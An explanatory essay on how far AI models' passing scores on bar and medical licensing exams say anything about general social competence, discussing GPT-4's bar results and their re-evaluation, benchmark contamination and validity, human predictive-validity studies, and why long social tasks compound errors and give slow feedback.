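# From Passing Professional Exams to General Social Competence in AI

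## What is being compared, and what would a larger step mean?

AI language models, programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, passed bar and medical licensing exams in 2023. People who pass those exams go on to work among clients, patients, opponents and officials. It is harder to say whether an AI system that passes is close to doing the same, partly because "a larger step" can mean several things. A dispute over a building contract illustrates the two achievements being compared.

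The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the non-profit that develops bar exam content for most of the United States, publishes practice questions for the multiple-choice part of the exam. In one question from NCBE's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016), a contractor agrees to build a company's headquarters for a fixed $100 million, including $6 million for structural steel. A tornado shuts down the country's biggest steel supplier, the price of steel rises by 20%, and the two sides agree orally to raise the contract price to $101 million. The contractor finishes on time, but the company pays $100 million and refuses to pay the rest. Candidates choose among four answers about whether the contractor is likely to win a suit for the remaining $1 million. They have to know that a change to a contract normally needs something new from both sides, but that courts can make an exception if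 the change was fair given unforeseen trouble. The contractor gave nothing new but probably wins under that exception. NCBE suggests about 38 minutes for a set of 21 questions, or less than two minutes each.

Now suppose the builder is a real client who has subcontractors to pay this month and fears a lawsuit she may not be able to afford. The company denies that anyone agreed to anything on the telephone, although its finance director sent an email that same afternoon approving the extra million, which the company's lawyers are keeping quiet about. The exam candidate could take the oral agreement as given, but the builder's lawyer has to prove it with a client who remembers the call badly. The lawyer must also find out what the client wants, which may well be $700,000 next month and another contract from the same company, rather than the full million in two years. The rule about unforeseen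 trouble still gives the builder something to threaten with, but applying it is now a small part of the lawyer's job.

The examiners have moved some way towards this kind of work. The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which 2,640 people completed at its first sitting in July 2026, covers client counselling and negotiation among other skills, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). In one practice case from NCBE's *Sample NextGen UBE Integrated Question Sets*, the candidate advises a tenant with a flooded apartment who writes that she can't afford to move. The landlord offers her another apartment in the same complex on a month-to-month lease, and the candidate names two drawbacks of the offer in about a sentence each. One acceptable answer is that the landlord could end the new lease with a month's notice.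 This is much closer to practice than the steel question, but the mediation session itself happens between questions, and the candidate takes no part in it. When public records contain a fact that hurts the landlord's side, the examiners give it to the candidate, who doesn't have to find it.

### The basic terms

A professional exam is a test that people must pass to enter a profession. According to The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, the purpose of the bar exam is to assure the public that new lawyers can competently advise and represent clients. The examiners therefore treat the score as a sign of competence in legal practice.

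A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A professional exam becomes a benchmark when someone gives it to a model and marks the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be outside the test.

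Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance. The index is near 0 when the leaders clearly differ and reaches 1 when they tie. A gap of two standard errors gives about 0.02, and a gap of a quarter of a standard error gives 0.94. The index can mislead on its own, because it can also be high when the top five models all score around 30%, and nobody would call that task solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. Reaching the human level doesn't by itself make a benchmark saturated either, because models may still differ from one another above that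 level.

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the word has no widely accepted definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, looks for autonomy, complex goals, the power to change things outside the conversation, and some generality, without choosing a single definition. A product meets its practical threshold for complex goals if it can take a high-level instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself. A system can therefore qualify as an agent by doing a very short task, so the label is little evidence of how it would handle the builder's dispute for nine months.

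The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working routine. It passes information between the model and its surroundings and, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes, structures the model's reasoning and planning. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with the full range of human mental abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. For social competence, the whole system still seems the right thing to test, because a lawyer also works with a diary, a filing cabinet and a secretary, and clients do not ask how the lawyer would manage without them.

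### What general social competence includes

General social competence is the ability to reach varied goals over time through other people and institutions that have their own aims. It has six parts, and the builder's lawyer needs all six.

The first skill is reading people, which means working out what others know, believe, want and feel. Psychologists call this theory of mind. Somebody has to notice, for example, that the company's lawyer answers freely about the telephone call but turns vague about the rest of that afternoon. The second skill is reaching a goal in conversation, such as getting a frightened client to tell the whole story, including the parts that embarrass her. Negotiating is more specific, and involves trading money against time and future business with a person who may gain by misleading you. The lawyer also works in a team, with an accountant who reconstructs the steel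 costs and a junior colleague who reads the correspondence, and has to know when to ask them questions and when to leave them alone.

Getting things done through institutions is a separate ability, because courts, banks and insurers have their own forms and deadlines, and their officials are free to refuse. Finally, the lawyer has to keep commitments and maintain a reputation over months. A promise made to the client in March may fall due in September, and an opponent whom the lawyer has deceived once will check every later statement. The definition includes the words "over time" because a swindler can be excellent at the other five abilities for a few weeks.

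The word "general" also matters, because a system that could only settle building disputes would not qualify. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a Second Thoughts blog post on abilities that benchmarks leave out, gives the everyday example of planning a child's summer activities, which many parents manage without sitting an exam. They have to learn what the child likes, match the camps' dates and age limits to the family's holidays, and coordinate with friends and other caregivers. They also have to decide when to chase a reply and when to assume the answer.

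Burnell and colleagues define the related concept of social cognition as the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately in social situations. General social competence requires more, since a negotiator can respond appropriately in every meeting and still fail to reach a settlement.

The comparison excludes physical presence. Handshakes, building site visits and physical bearing all matter in human affairs, but a system that lacks them may lack only a body. The OECD makes a similar distinction in its AI Capability Indicators, which rate social interaction on a separate scale from manipulation and robotic intelligence. Excluding the body makes the step smaller than the one a person takes on leaving law school, but the comparison still covers a lot of modern work because so much of it is done through email, documents and calls.

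### Exams set against life in society

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) describes much of the difference. It calls some problems "tame", such as solving an equation or working out the structure of a chemical compound. The task is clear, and so is whether one has solved it. It calls others "wicked", such as where to put a freeway or what to do about crime. The facts one needs for a wicked problem depend on the solution one has in mind, work stops when time or money runs out, and every attempt has lasting effects. The paper is about public policy, but several of its distinctions also apply to smaller dealings between people.

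| Property | Professional exam | Life in society |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the facts | The examiners, who leave out nothing that the answer depends on | Nobody in full; one has to find them, and some people hide them |
| Whether a correct answer exists | Yes, and the examiners fix it in advance | Seldom; outcomes are better or worse, and differently so for different people |
| Whether others react | No; the question stays the same whatever the candidate does | Yes; clients, opponents and officials adjust to each move |
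| How long it lasts | Minutes for a question, days for the whole exam | Weeks to years, often without a clear end |
| Whether one can undo mistakes | Mostly; a wrong answer costs marks | Often not; a signed contract or a broken promise has lasting effects |
| Who judges success | Examiners with a marking scheme | Everyone affected, by standards that may conflict |

The two columns are extremes. Many social tasks are fairly tame, such as looking up a court's filing deadline. No single row makes a task hard in the way the builder's dispute is. Rittel and Webber give chess as an example of a tame problem, even though the opponent reacts to every move, because its rules are finite and a lost game rarely matters to anyone else. The company's lawyers react too, but they also hold facts that the builder lacks, no rulebook lists all the moves open to them, and the builder cannot start the dispute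 over.

### Three meanings of "a larger step"

A "larger step" could mean that AI takes longer to get from passing professional exams to general social competence than it took to make earlier advances. Measuring this requires a start date and an end date. Pass marks on the exams provide the start date, but general social competence has no pass mark, so someone has to choose a standard for it. The end date may differ by years depending on whether that standard is an ordinary adult or a first-rate litigator.

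Another claim is that the larger step is one of kind: acting in society needs an ability that exams do not require, so more of whatever raised exam scores would not be enough. The table makes this claim look plausible, and Rittel and Webber thought that the social professions had gone wrong by copying the thinking style of science. In the same year, however, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued nearly the opposite about machines. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) held that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. On his account, a problem looks ill-structured whenever the solver has to draw on a very large store of possibly relevant knowledge or on feedback about the effects of its actions. Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need unknown concepts or techniques to handle such problems. One can accept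 everything in the table and still agree with him, since its six rows describe tasks, and two very different tasks may draw on the same ability.

The remaining claim is about distance, meaning how far AI is below people at a given date. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and systems the same tasks under the same conditions and reporting the share of people whom the system outperforms. If a model beat 90% of people on an exam and 40% of them at negotiating, it would have further to go at negotiating. The result depends heavily on which people are tested, and Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most such adults have never studied law, so a model that barely passed the bar exam would beat nearly all of them, but its score would be low compared with those of newly qualified lawyers. The same adults have dealt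 with other people all their lives, so they would be a more experienced comparison group for social tasks. Percentiles are only one possible unit for the size of a step, and a different unit can change which step is larger.

Each claim can be true without the others. Even if social skill rests on the same abilities as exam skill, and AI is equally far below people on both, the step could still take longer, because a nine-month negotiation yields one result in nine months, while a developer can mark thousands of exam answers in an afternoon. The skills could also differ only in kind. A model could hold the same rank among people at exams and at negotiating, and improve equally fast at both, but need separate training for each because training for one doesn't improve the other. A difference in distance alone is perhaps the easiest to mistake for something else. A model may negotiate far worse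 than people this month because nobody has trained it to negotiate, and a year of ordinary training might close the gap.

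## What does a passing exam score show about a person, and about a model?

Language models went from failing the bar exam in December 2022 to passing it in March 2023. When a person passes, we have a reason to believe they can start practising law. How strongly a pass supports the same belief about a model depends on how the model got its score and on why exam scores predict anything about people.

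### How GPT-4 passed the bar exam

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave a full practice version of the exam's multiple-choice part to GPT-3.5, a model closely related to the one behind the first ChatGPT. With the best instructions they could find, it answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and about 68% for the average student. It reached a passing standard in evidence and in torts (the law of civil wrongs), and Bommarito and Katz predicted that some model would soon pass the whole multiple-choice part.

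GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, also took the other parts. The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use, lasts 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six essays, and 80 from two "performance tests". In each performance test, the candidate receives a file of documents and a small library of legal sources and has 90 minutes to write a document such as a memo to a senior colleague. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273.

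Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that GPT-4 scored 75.7% on the multiple-choice part, 4.2 out of 6 on both kinds of written task, and 297 in total. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 298, against 213 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's best subject was contracts, which covers the example of the tornado and the steel price. It scored 88% there, where students average 70%. It did worse than students in torts and constitutional law, and in the essays it miscalculated who should inherit the assets of an invalid trust. Katz and colleagues gave it the parts of each written question one at a time because this produced fuller answers, whereas a human candidate has to break up the question alone.

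OpenAI wrote that this score was around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5's was in the bottom 10%. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went further in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), calling the result proof that an AI program can "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". The claims that GPT-4 passed the exam, that it outscored most test takers and that it can do complex legal work are progressively stronger.

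### The top 10% of which people?

OpenAI's report cited published score distributions for most of the exams but not for the bar exam, for which NCBE doesn't release percentiles. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned only a chart that was generally available online. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martinez (2024) searched for such charts and found that the best-known ones came from Illinois. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July. GPT-4 drops to about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

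About 23% of July candidates nationally have taken the exam before, so Martinez estimated a separate distribution for first-time takers. Their average score is 287.6. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and calculated its width from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than 62% of first-time takers.

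Anyone can check the next step by subtraction. Out of 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270 and fail in most states. Another 31 score between 270 and 298, and 38 score higher than GPT-4. The model therefore beats 31 of the 69 people who pass, or 45%. (The abstract of the paper gives 48%, but that is its figure for a score of 300.)

| People compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
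|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

On the written tasks, which resemble a lawyer's daily work more than the multiple-choice questions do, GPT-4 ranked below about 85% of the people who passed. That rank depends on marks given by two of Katz and colleagues, a law professor and a practising lawyer, who compared the model's answers with sample good answers from state bars and agreed on a score. Official graders work from a detailed marking guide and first mark 30 trial essays blind until their scores are consistent. Martinez also points out that nobody knows what marks the sample answers had received. If the model's written score were nine points too generous, its rank on that part among first-time takers would fall from the 42nd to the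 24th percentile. Katz and colleagues say they marked conservatively, and that outside readers who saw a selection of the answers judged them at least as good. They rejected Martinez's conclusion when his draft appeared, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

The multiple-choice score has held up better. Martinez repeated that part 50 times and got 75.6%, practically the same figure. He also found that the score varied with the wording of the instructions. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the instructions included several worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), on a Polish legal qualifying exam, gives a related warning that people easily overstate a model's "pass" when they do not report such settings.

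GPT-4 still passed. It scored 28 points above the usual passing mark, and Martinez accepts that the essay scores would have to be wildly wrong to change that result. He puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so GPT-4 still improved on it by some 60 percentile points. His analysis undermines the rank and the claim about legal work. Compared with people who had just qualified, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at the writing.

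### Medical licences and a more recent test

*Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 averaged 85% over three sittings of the written German medical licensing exam and passed all three. GPT-3.5 averaged 58% and passed one, and the students averaged 76%. *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots’ competence in economics* summarises a 2023 study by Nori and colleagues in which GPT-4 also exceeded the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam.

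*From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader test, KMMLU-Pro, built from the licensing exams of 14 Korean professions, including law, accountancy, pharmacy and medicine. Its 2,822 questions come from the most recent year's exams, and the researchers plan to replace them annually to keep them out of models' training data. Where possible, they apply the official pass rules, which for most licences require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject.

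The best result was 12 passes out of 14, by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 answered slightly more questions correctly overall, 78.1% against 77.7%, but passed only 10 exams because it had more serious gaps in its knowledge. The leading models passed most of the medical exams and few of the legal ones. Law differs between countries far more than anatomy does, so a model trained mostly on American law would be poorly prepared for a Korean legal exam. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and are now several generations old, so the number of passes is a poor guide to what current systems can do. The pattern of results is more useful, because it shows that a model can be ready for one licence and not for another, a difference hidden by a single average score.

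### What a score forecasts about a person

Medical educators have long worried about the limits of written exams. In 1990 the American educator George Miller drew clinical competence as a pyramid with four levels. At the base, the student *knows* facts, for instance that chest pain can mean a heart attack. At the second level, the student *knows how* to use them, and can decide from a written case which test to order. At the third, the student *shows how* by questioning and examining a patient while an examiner watches. The top level is what the doctor *does* in an ordinary clinic when nobody is marking.

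Multiple-choice questions assess the lower two levels. The bar exam's performance tests arguably assess the third for one skill, legal drafting, because candidates have to write a memo, but they never have to question a client.

Medicine has an exam for that kind of skill, the objective structured clinical examination, which Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee described in 1975. Candidates rotate through a series of rooms, with a fixed time and a fixed task in each. In many rooms an actor plays a patient from a script, with the same symptoms, worries and evasions for every candidate. The actor or an examiner fills in a checklist on whether the candidate asked about the right things and how they behaved towards the patient. From 2004 the US licensing exam included a one-day version in which each candidate saw 12 actors for 15 minutes each. The organisers suspended it in 2020 because of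 the pandemic and abandoned it in 2021, although medical schools still run their own versions.

An exam with actors is expensive, and its value depends on whether it predicts anything that a written exam doesn't. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict later performance outside the test. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues measured this in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (2007). They followed 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's clinical exam with actors between 1993 and 1996, and counted the later complaints from patients and others that regulators investigated and found to have substance. Doctors whose communication score was two standard deviations lower had 38% more of these complaints, or about 1.2 more per 100 doctors a year. The communication score still helped to predict complaints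 after they adjusted for the written exam's score on clinical decisions.

This is probably the best evidence that watching how people deal with others adds something to a written exam. The effect is modest, apparently a rise from roughly three complaints per 100 doctors a year to roughly four, so nearly all of the poor communicators received no complaints in any given year. Complaints are also a crude measure of bad practice, because many patients with reason to complain never do.

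For *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (2011), Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck interviewed hundreds of lawyers, judges, teachers, students and clients about what makes a lawyer effective, and identified 26 factors. These include legal research and analysis, negotiation, listening, and seeing the world through the eyes of others. They then tested more than 1,100 graduates of two Californian law schools and collected ratings of their work from the graduates themselves, their colleagues and their supervisors. Law school admission test scores and undergraduate grades predicted law school grades, but had little relation to most of the 26 factors. A questionnaire about past experience and a test using written workplace dilemmas were related to most of them.

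The study looked at the admission test, not the bar exam, and people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues can be too generous. The new tests' correlations with the ratings were also small, mostly below 0.3. Still, the written dilemmas show that a paper test can detect some practical ability in people if its questions are practical.

Research on the bar exam has mostly used disciplinary records. Jeffrey Kinsler (2017) found that Tennessee lawyers who had needed more attempts to pass were more likely to be disciplined later, particularly early in their careers. Robert Anderson and Derek Muller (2019) found that California lawyers with weaker exam results were also more likely to be disciplined or lose their licence. They called the predictive power modest, and their public data were incomplete. Disciplinary records cover the worst conduct, such as taking clients' money or ignoring their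 letters, and do not distinguish an adequate negotiator from an excellent one. Lawyers who practise alone are also disciplined more often than those in large firms.

A correlation of 0.3, about the upper end of what such studies find, is easy to overrate. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in later performance that exam scores account for, which is 9%. The other 91% is related to other things, including luck and measurement error. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the exam will also be in the top half in practice, compared with 50 by chance. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the exam can expect to be 0.3 standard deviations above average in practice, at about the 62nd percentile. This is useful to a licensing board with thousands of candidates, but it is weak evidence for a client with one lawyer.

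The true relation between exam scores and performance in practice is probably stronger than these studies can show, because people who failed never got to practise and so could not be included. Suppose that the correlation is 0.5 among all candidates, and that the board admits the top half. The exam scores of those admitted vary less, with a standard deviation 0.60 times that of the whole pool. The correlation among them is then 0.5 × 0.60 / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.36), or 0.33. The exam accounts for 25% of the variance in performance across the whole pool, but a researcher who studies only the licensed half would find 11%.

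### Why the same score is weaker evidence about a model

Researchers could compare the Canadian doctors' exam scores with records from their years of practice. No one has tracked thousands of AI models in a similar way, so there is no comparable correlation for AI, and it is risky to assume that the human one applies. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues that a test score matters only for the conclusions someone can draw from it. For example, nobody accepts even a high score from a candidate who saw the exam paper the night before.

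Examiners can leave ordinary social skills out of an exam because nearly every candidate already has some. A woman who sits the bar exam at 26 has spent most of her life getting on with teachers, flatmates and employers. She has probably persuaded a landlord to return a deposit and noticed when a friend said yes but meant no. She might not know enough law, so the examiners test that. A firm that hires her relies on both her score and what it can reasonably assume about an adult with two degrees. When a model gets the same score, the firm can assume very little else about it.

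Exam results may also forecast people's conduct partly because passing takes months of steady work. Someone who keeps to a study plan is perhaps more likely to answer a client's letters, which would help to explain the link between bar results and professional discipline. A model doesn't need such habits to get its score. Statistical studies of many benchmarks at once can test whether abilities occur together in models, as they tend to in people.

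OpenAI's figures suggest that exam scores show little about how a model behaves towards people. GPT-4 was first trained to predict text, then trained on human judgements to follow instructions and behave acceptably. On the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's exams, it averaged 73.7% before the second stage and 74.0% after it. The second stage was the one most concerned with how the model treats its users, yet an employer who saw only these scores could not have told the two versions apart.

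#### Had the model seen the questions?

A model's training text may include the questions on a test or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI checked for it by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each exam question and searching the training data for them. It found no overlap for the bar exam. On the law school admission test, 39% of the questions overlapped, but the model's score went up when OpenAI left those questions out. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on its results.

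The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called this method superficial in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), because the search would miss a question posted with the names and numbers changed. They had better evidence from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The researcher Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and its training data ended that month. A programmer who could solve the earlier problems could also solve some easy ones published a week later, so the model must have been remembering at least part of the solutions.

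OpenAI's case is stronger on the bar exam than on Codeforces. Katz and colleagues used essay questions and performance tests from July 2022, ten months after the training data ended, so the model could hardly have memorised them. Their multiple-choice questions, however, came from earlier sittings. The model had also presumably read many answers to similar essay questions, since examiners return to the same doctrines every year. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data to check. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), on training Meta's Llama models for the multiple-choice part, also offers no guarantee about what those models had already read.

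Martinez adds that a model with so much law stored in it is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the books open. Examiners forbid books because they want to know what a candidate has understood well enough to remember. A lawyer's memory also comes from reading, but a model retains nearly everything, so what it remembers doesn't show examiners what it has understood.

#### Does the exam measure the same thing in a model?

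Even if the questions were uncontaminated, there would still be the problem of construct validity, which Narayanan and Kapoor list with contamination among the hard problems in evaluating language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have it for one kind of test taker and lack it for another. For example, a spelling test normally measures how well a child can spell, but if the child has a dictionary, it measures how quickly they can look up words.

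In their essay on professional benchmarks, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's bar exam results show very little about how it will do with a professional's real problems. Exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a working lawyer's tasks, so a model that has read thousands of them can get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. The exam also puts heavy weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and little on practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see studies of professionals who use AI in their work. In medicine, only trials with real users show the gap between knowing the answer and getting it across to a worried patient.

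Other benchmarks are open to the same complaint. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38% took at least some of their material from human exams or other existing sources. Only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. One example in the review is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. That suits teenagers working by hand, but a model's success on these questions doesn't show how well it handles awkward numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, because it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own, and experts who read the same paper agreed with each other only moderately.

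A good reply to all this is that the exam scores rose together with much else. OpenAI did no special training for the exams, but between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the share of correct answers rose from 70% to 86% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 48% to 67% on short programming tasks. OpenAI also showed people both models' answers to 5,214 requests, mostly from ordinary users, without saying which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time. If GPT-4 had passed the bar exam only through memorization, users would have had no reason to notice an improvement. Some of the early signs of shallow reasoning faded too. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had got ChatGPT to fail a business school question by changing incidental details, but a reader of AI Snake Oil who put the altered question to GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time.

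The reply is much stronger as a claim about which model is more useful than as a claim about how much more useful it is. In 2023 GPT-4 had a higher bar exam score than GPT-3.5 and was also more useful. But although OpenAI put the two models about 80 percentile points apart on that exam, users preferred GPT-3.5's answer or had no preference in three cases out of ten. GPT-4 also did no better than GPT-3.5 on three exams in which essays count heavily, which call for judgement about what a reader will find clear or persuasive. Both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the test for US graduate schools, and 2 out of 5 on each of the two advanced English exams for American high-school students.

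## Why might acting in society be a larger step than passing exams?

A candidate who gets one bar exam question wrong loses a mark, but revealing how little the builder would accept may effectively end the negotiation, even if the builder's lawyer handled the other 99 emails and calls well.

### Errors compound unless somebody repairs them

Suppose a lawyer handling a dispute must take 100 actions, each with a 99% chance of going right, and a single mistake is enough to lose. The chance of winning is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the lawyer catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes before they do harm, only one action in a thousand goes badly wrong, and the chance of winning rises to about 90%.

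Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) present the same calculation more hopefully in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task with a 50% chance of success has ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This length rises from about 69 steps at 99% accuracy to about 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement that would barely change an exam score makes it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long.

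The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, stay equally likely throughout and go uncorrected. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, yet the best model in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

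Researchers don't yet know how an agent's risk of failure changes during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted agents' results on software and research tasks well. He dropped the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), because a new analysis suggested that the rate falls as a task goes on, and falls further for people than for agents. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proved that such data can't settle the question. Successes on very long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, so the rate can seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. In four experiments, Zhao asked models for twice as many steps and found that they did worse even on the early steps, which were the same in both versions. An agent that drafts a good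 letter as a separate task might therefore draft a worse one in the middle of a long case.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the sets.

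If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, that figure would have been only 61%. It is higher because the errors cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% when it had to get the same question right four times, so it failed nearly the same questions every time. This clustering makes perfect runs more common, but it also means asking the model again won't reveal most of its mistakes.

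The benchmark has little to do with social skill. Only 12 of its questions test implied meaning, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. People got 91% right when they answered the original version of each question once, but nobody measured how consistent they would have been over 16 answers.

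Evidence from agentic tasks is older and less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models and found that two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes producing the same result when a task is repeated and predicting when a failure is likely. Newer models are improving faster, at least on short questions. The share of perfect sets in Humanity's First Exam rose from 50% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% with Fable 5.2.

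The best reply to the compounding argument is that reliability may depend on one or two abilities that models still lack, namely noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from little data. A model that could do both as well as people might not need to become reliable one task at a time. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this case in a 2025 exchange with Narayanan (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Ordinary life also offers many chances to correct mistakes. A bank may ask whether you meant to pay £10,000, or a client may say that she meant something else. But some mistakes benefit the other side, and the company's lawyers will not point out that the builder has asked for too little.

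### Slow and noisy feedback

Correcting a mistake requires some sign that you made one. Software either passes its tests or fails them, and a program can check a formal proof line by line, so developers can let a model attempt millions of such problems and reinforce whatever works. A negotiation gives one result after months, and the result is hard to interpret. The builder may get her $700,000 because her lawyer was skilful, or because the company wanted to close its accounts before the end of the year. If one style of negotiating settles 55% of disputes and another settles 50%, a researcher would need about 1,560 disputes handled in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Friendship gives even poorer feedback, since a friend you have hurt may only ring less often.

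In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn most complex work as self-driving cars have, in real settings and at a pace limited by the consequences of errors. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but this took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads. Some failures also appear only once a system is in wide use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, for example, describes driverless Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another.

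Results from early 2025 fit this view. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that AI agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Ord noted that the tasks he analyzed could all be scored automatically and involved no other agents. The models studied are now many generations old.

Cotra answered that learning may transfer. Ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real cases a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that such strong transfer would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client.

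The shortage of feedback also varies greatly between social tasks. A company that answers a million customer complaints a month learns within days which replies made customers come back angrier. The argument is much stronger for long, rare dealings, such as a merger or the builder's dispute.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A good negotiator can sense that the other side is about to give way, but may be unable to say how they know. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox and have argued that some jobs were hard to automate because programmers could not write rules that the workers couldn't state.

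Language models have weakened this argument considerably, because they learn from examples and follow the rules of English usage even though nobody has ever written them all down. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a narrower version that is harder to answer, which is that much of what people in an organisation know is never recorded where a model could learn from it. Everyone at the construction company may know that the finance director approves nothing on a Friday, though nobody has put it in an email. A new employee picks this up in a few months. A model with access to the company's messages and meetings might too, but what it learned would help it little at the next company, and privacy rules might stop it from using that knowledge there.

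In a related claim, now called Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution has had almost no time to shape our ability to do algebra. People often extend the paradox to social skills, which also feel easy to us.

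It is doubtful whether the evolutionary argument extends to social skill. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* applies it only to skills that are both very old and highly valuable for survival, and suggests that basic communication, though old, faced little pressure to improve for a long time. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, however, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) includes navigating complex social environments among the things evolution shaped our brains to do. If he is right, social skill should be among the harder things for AI to match.

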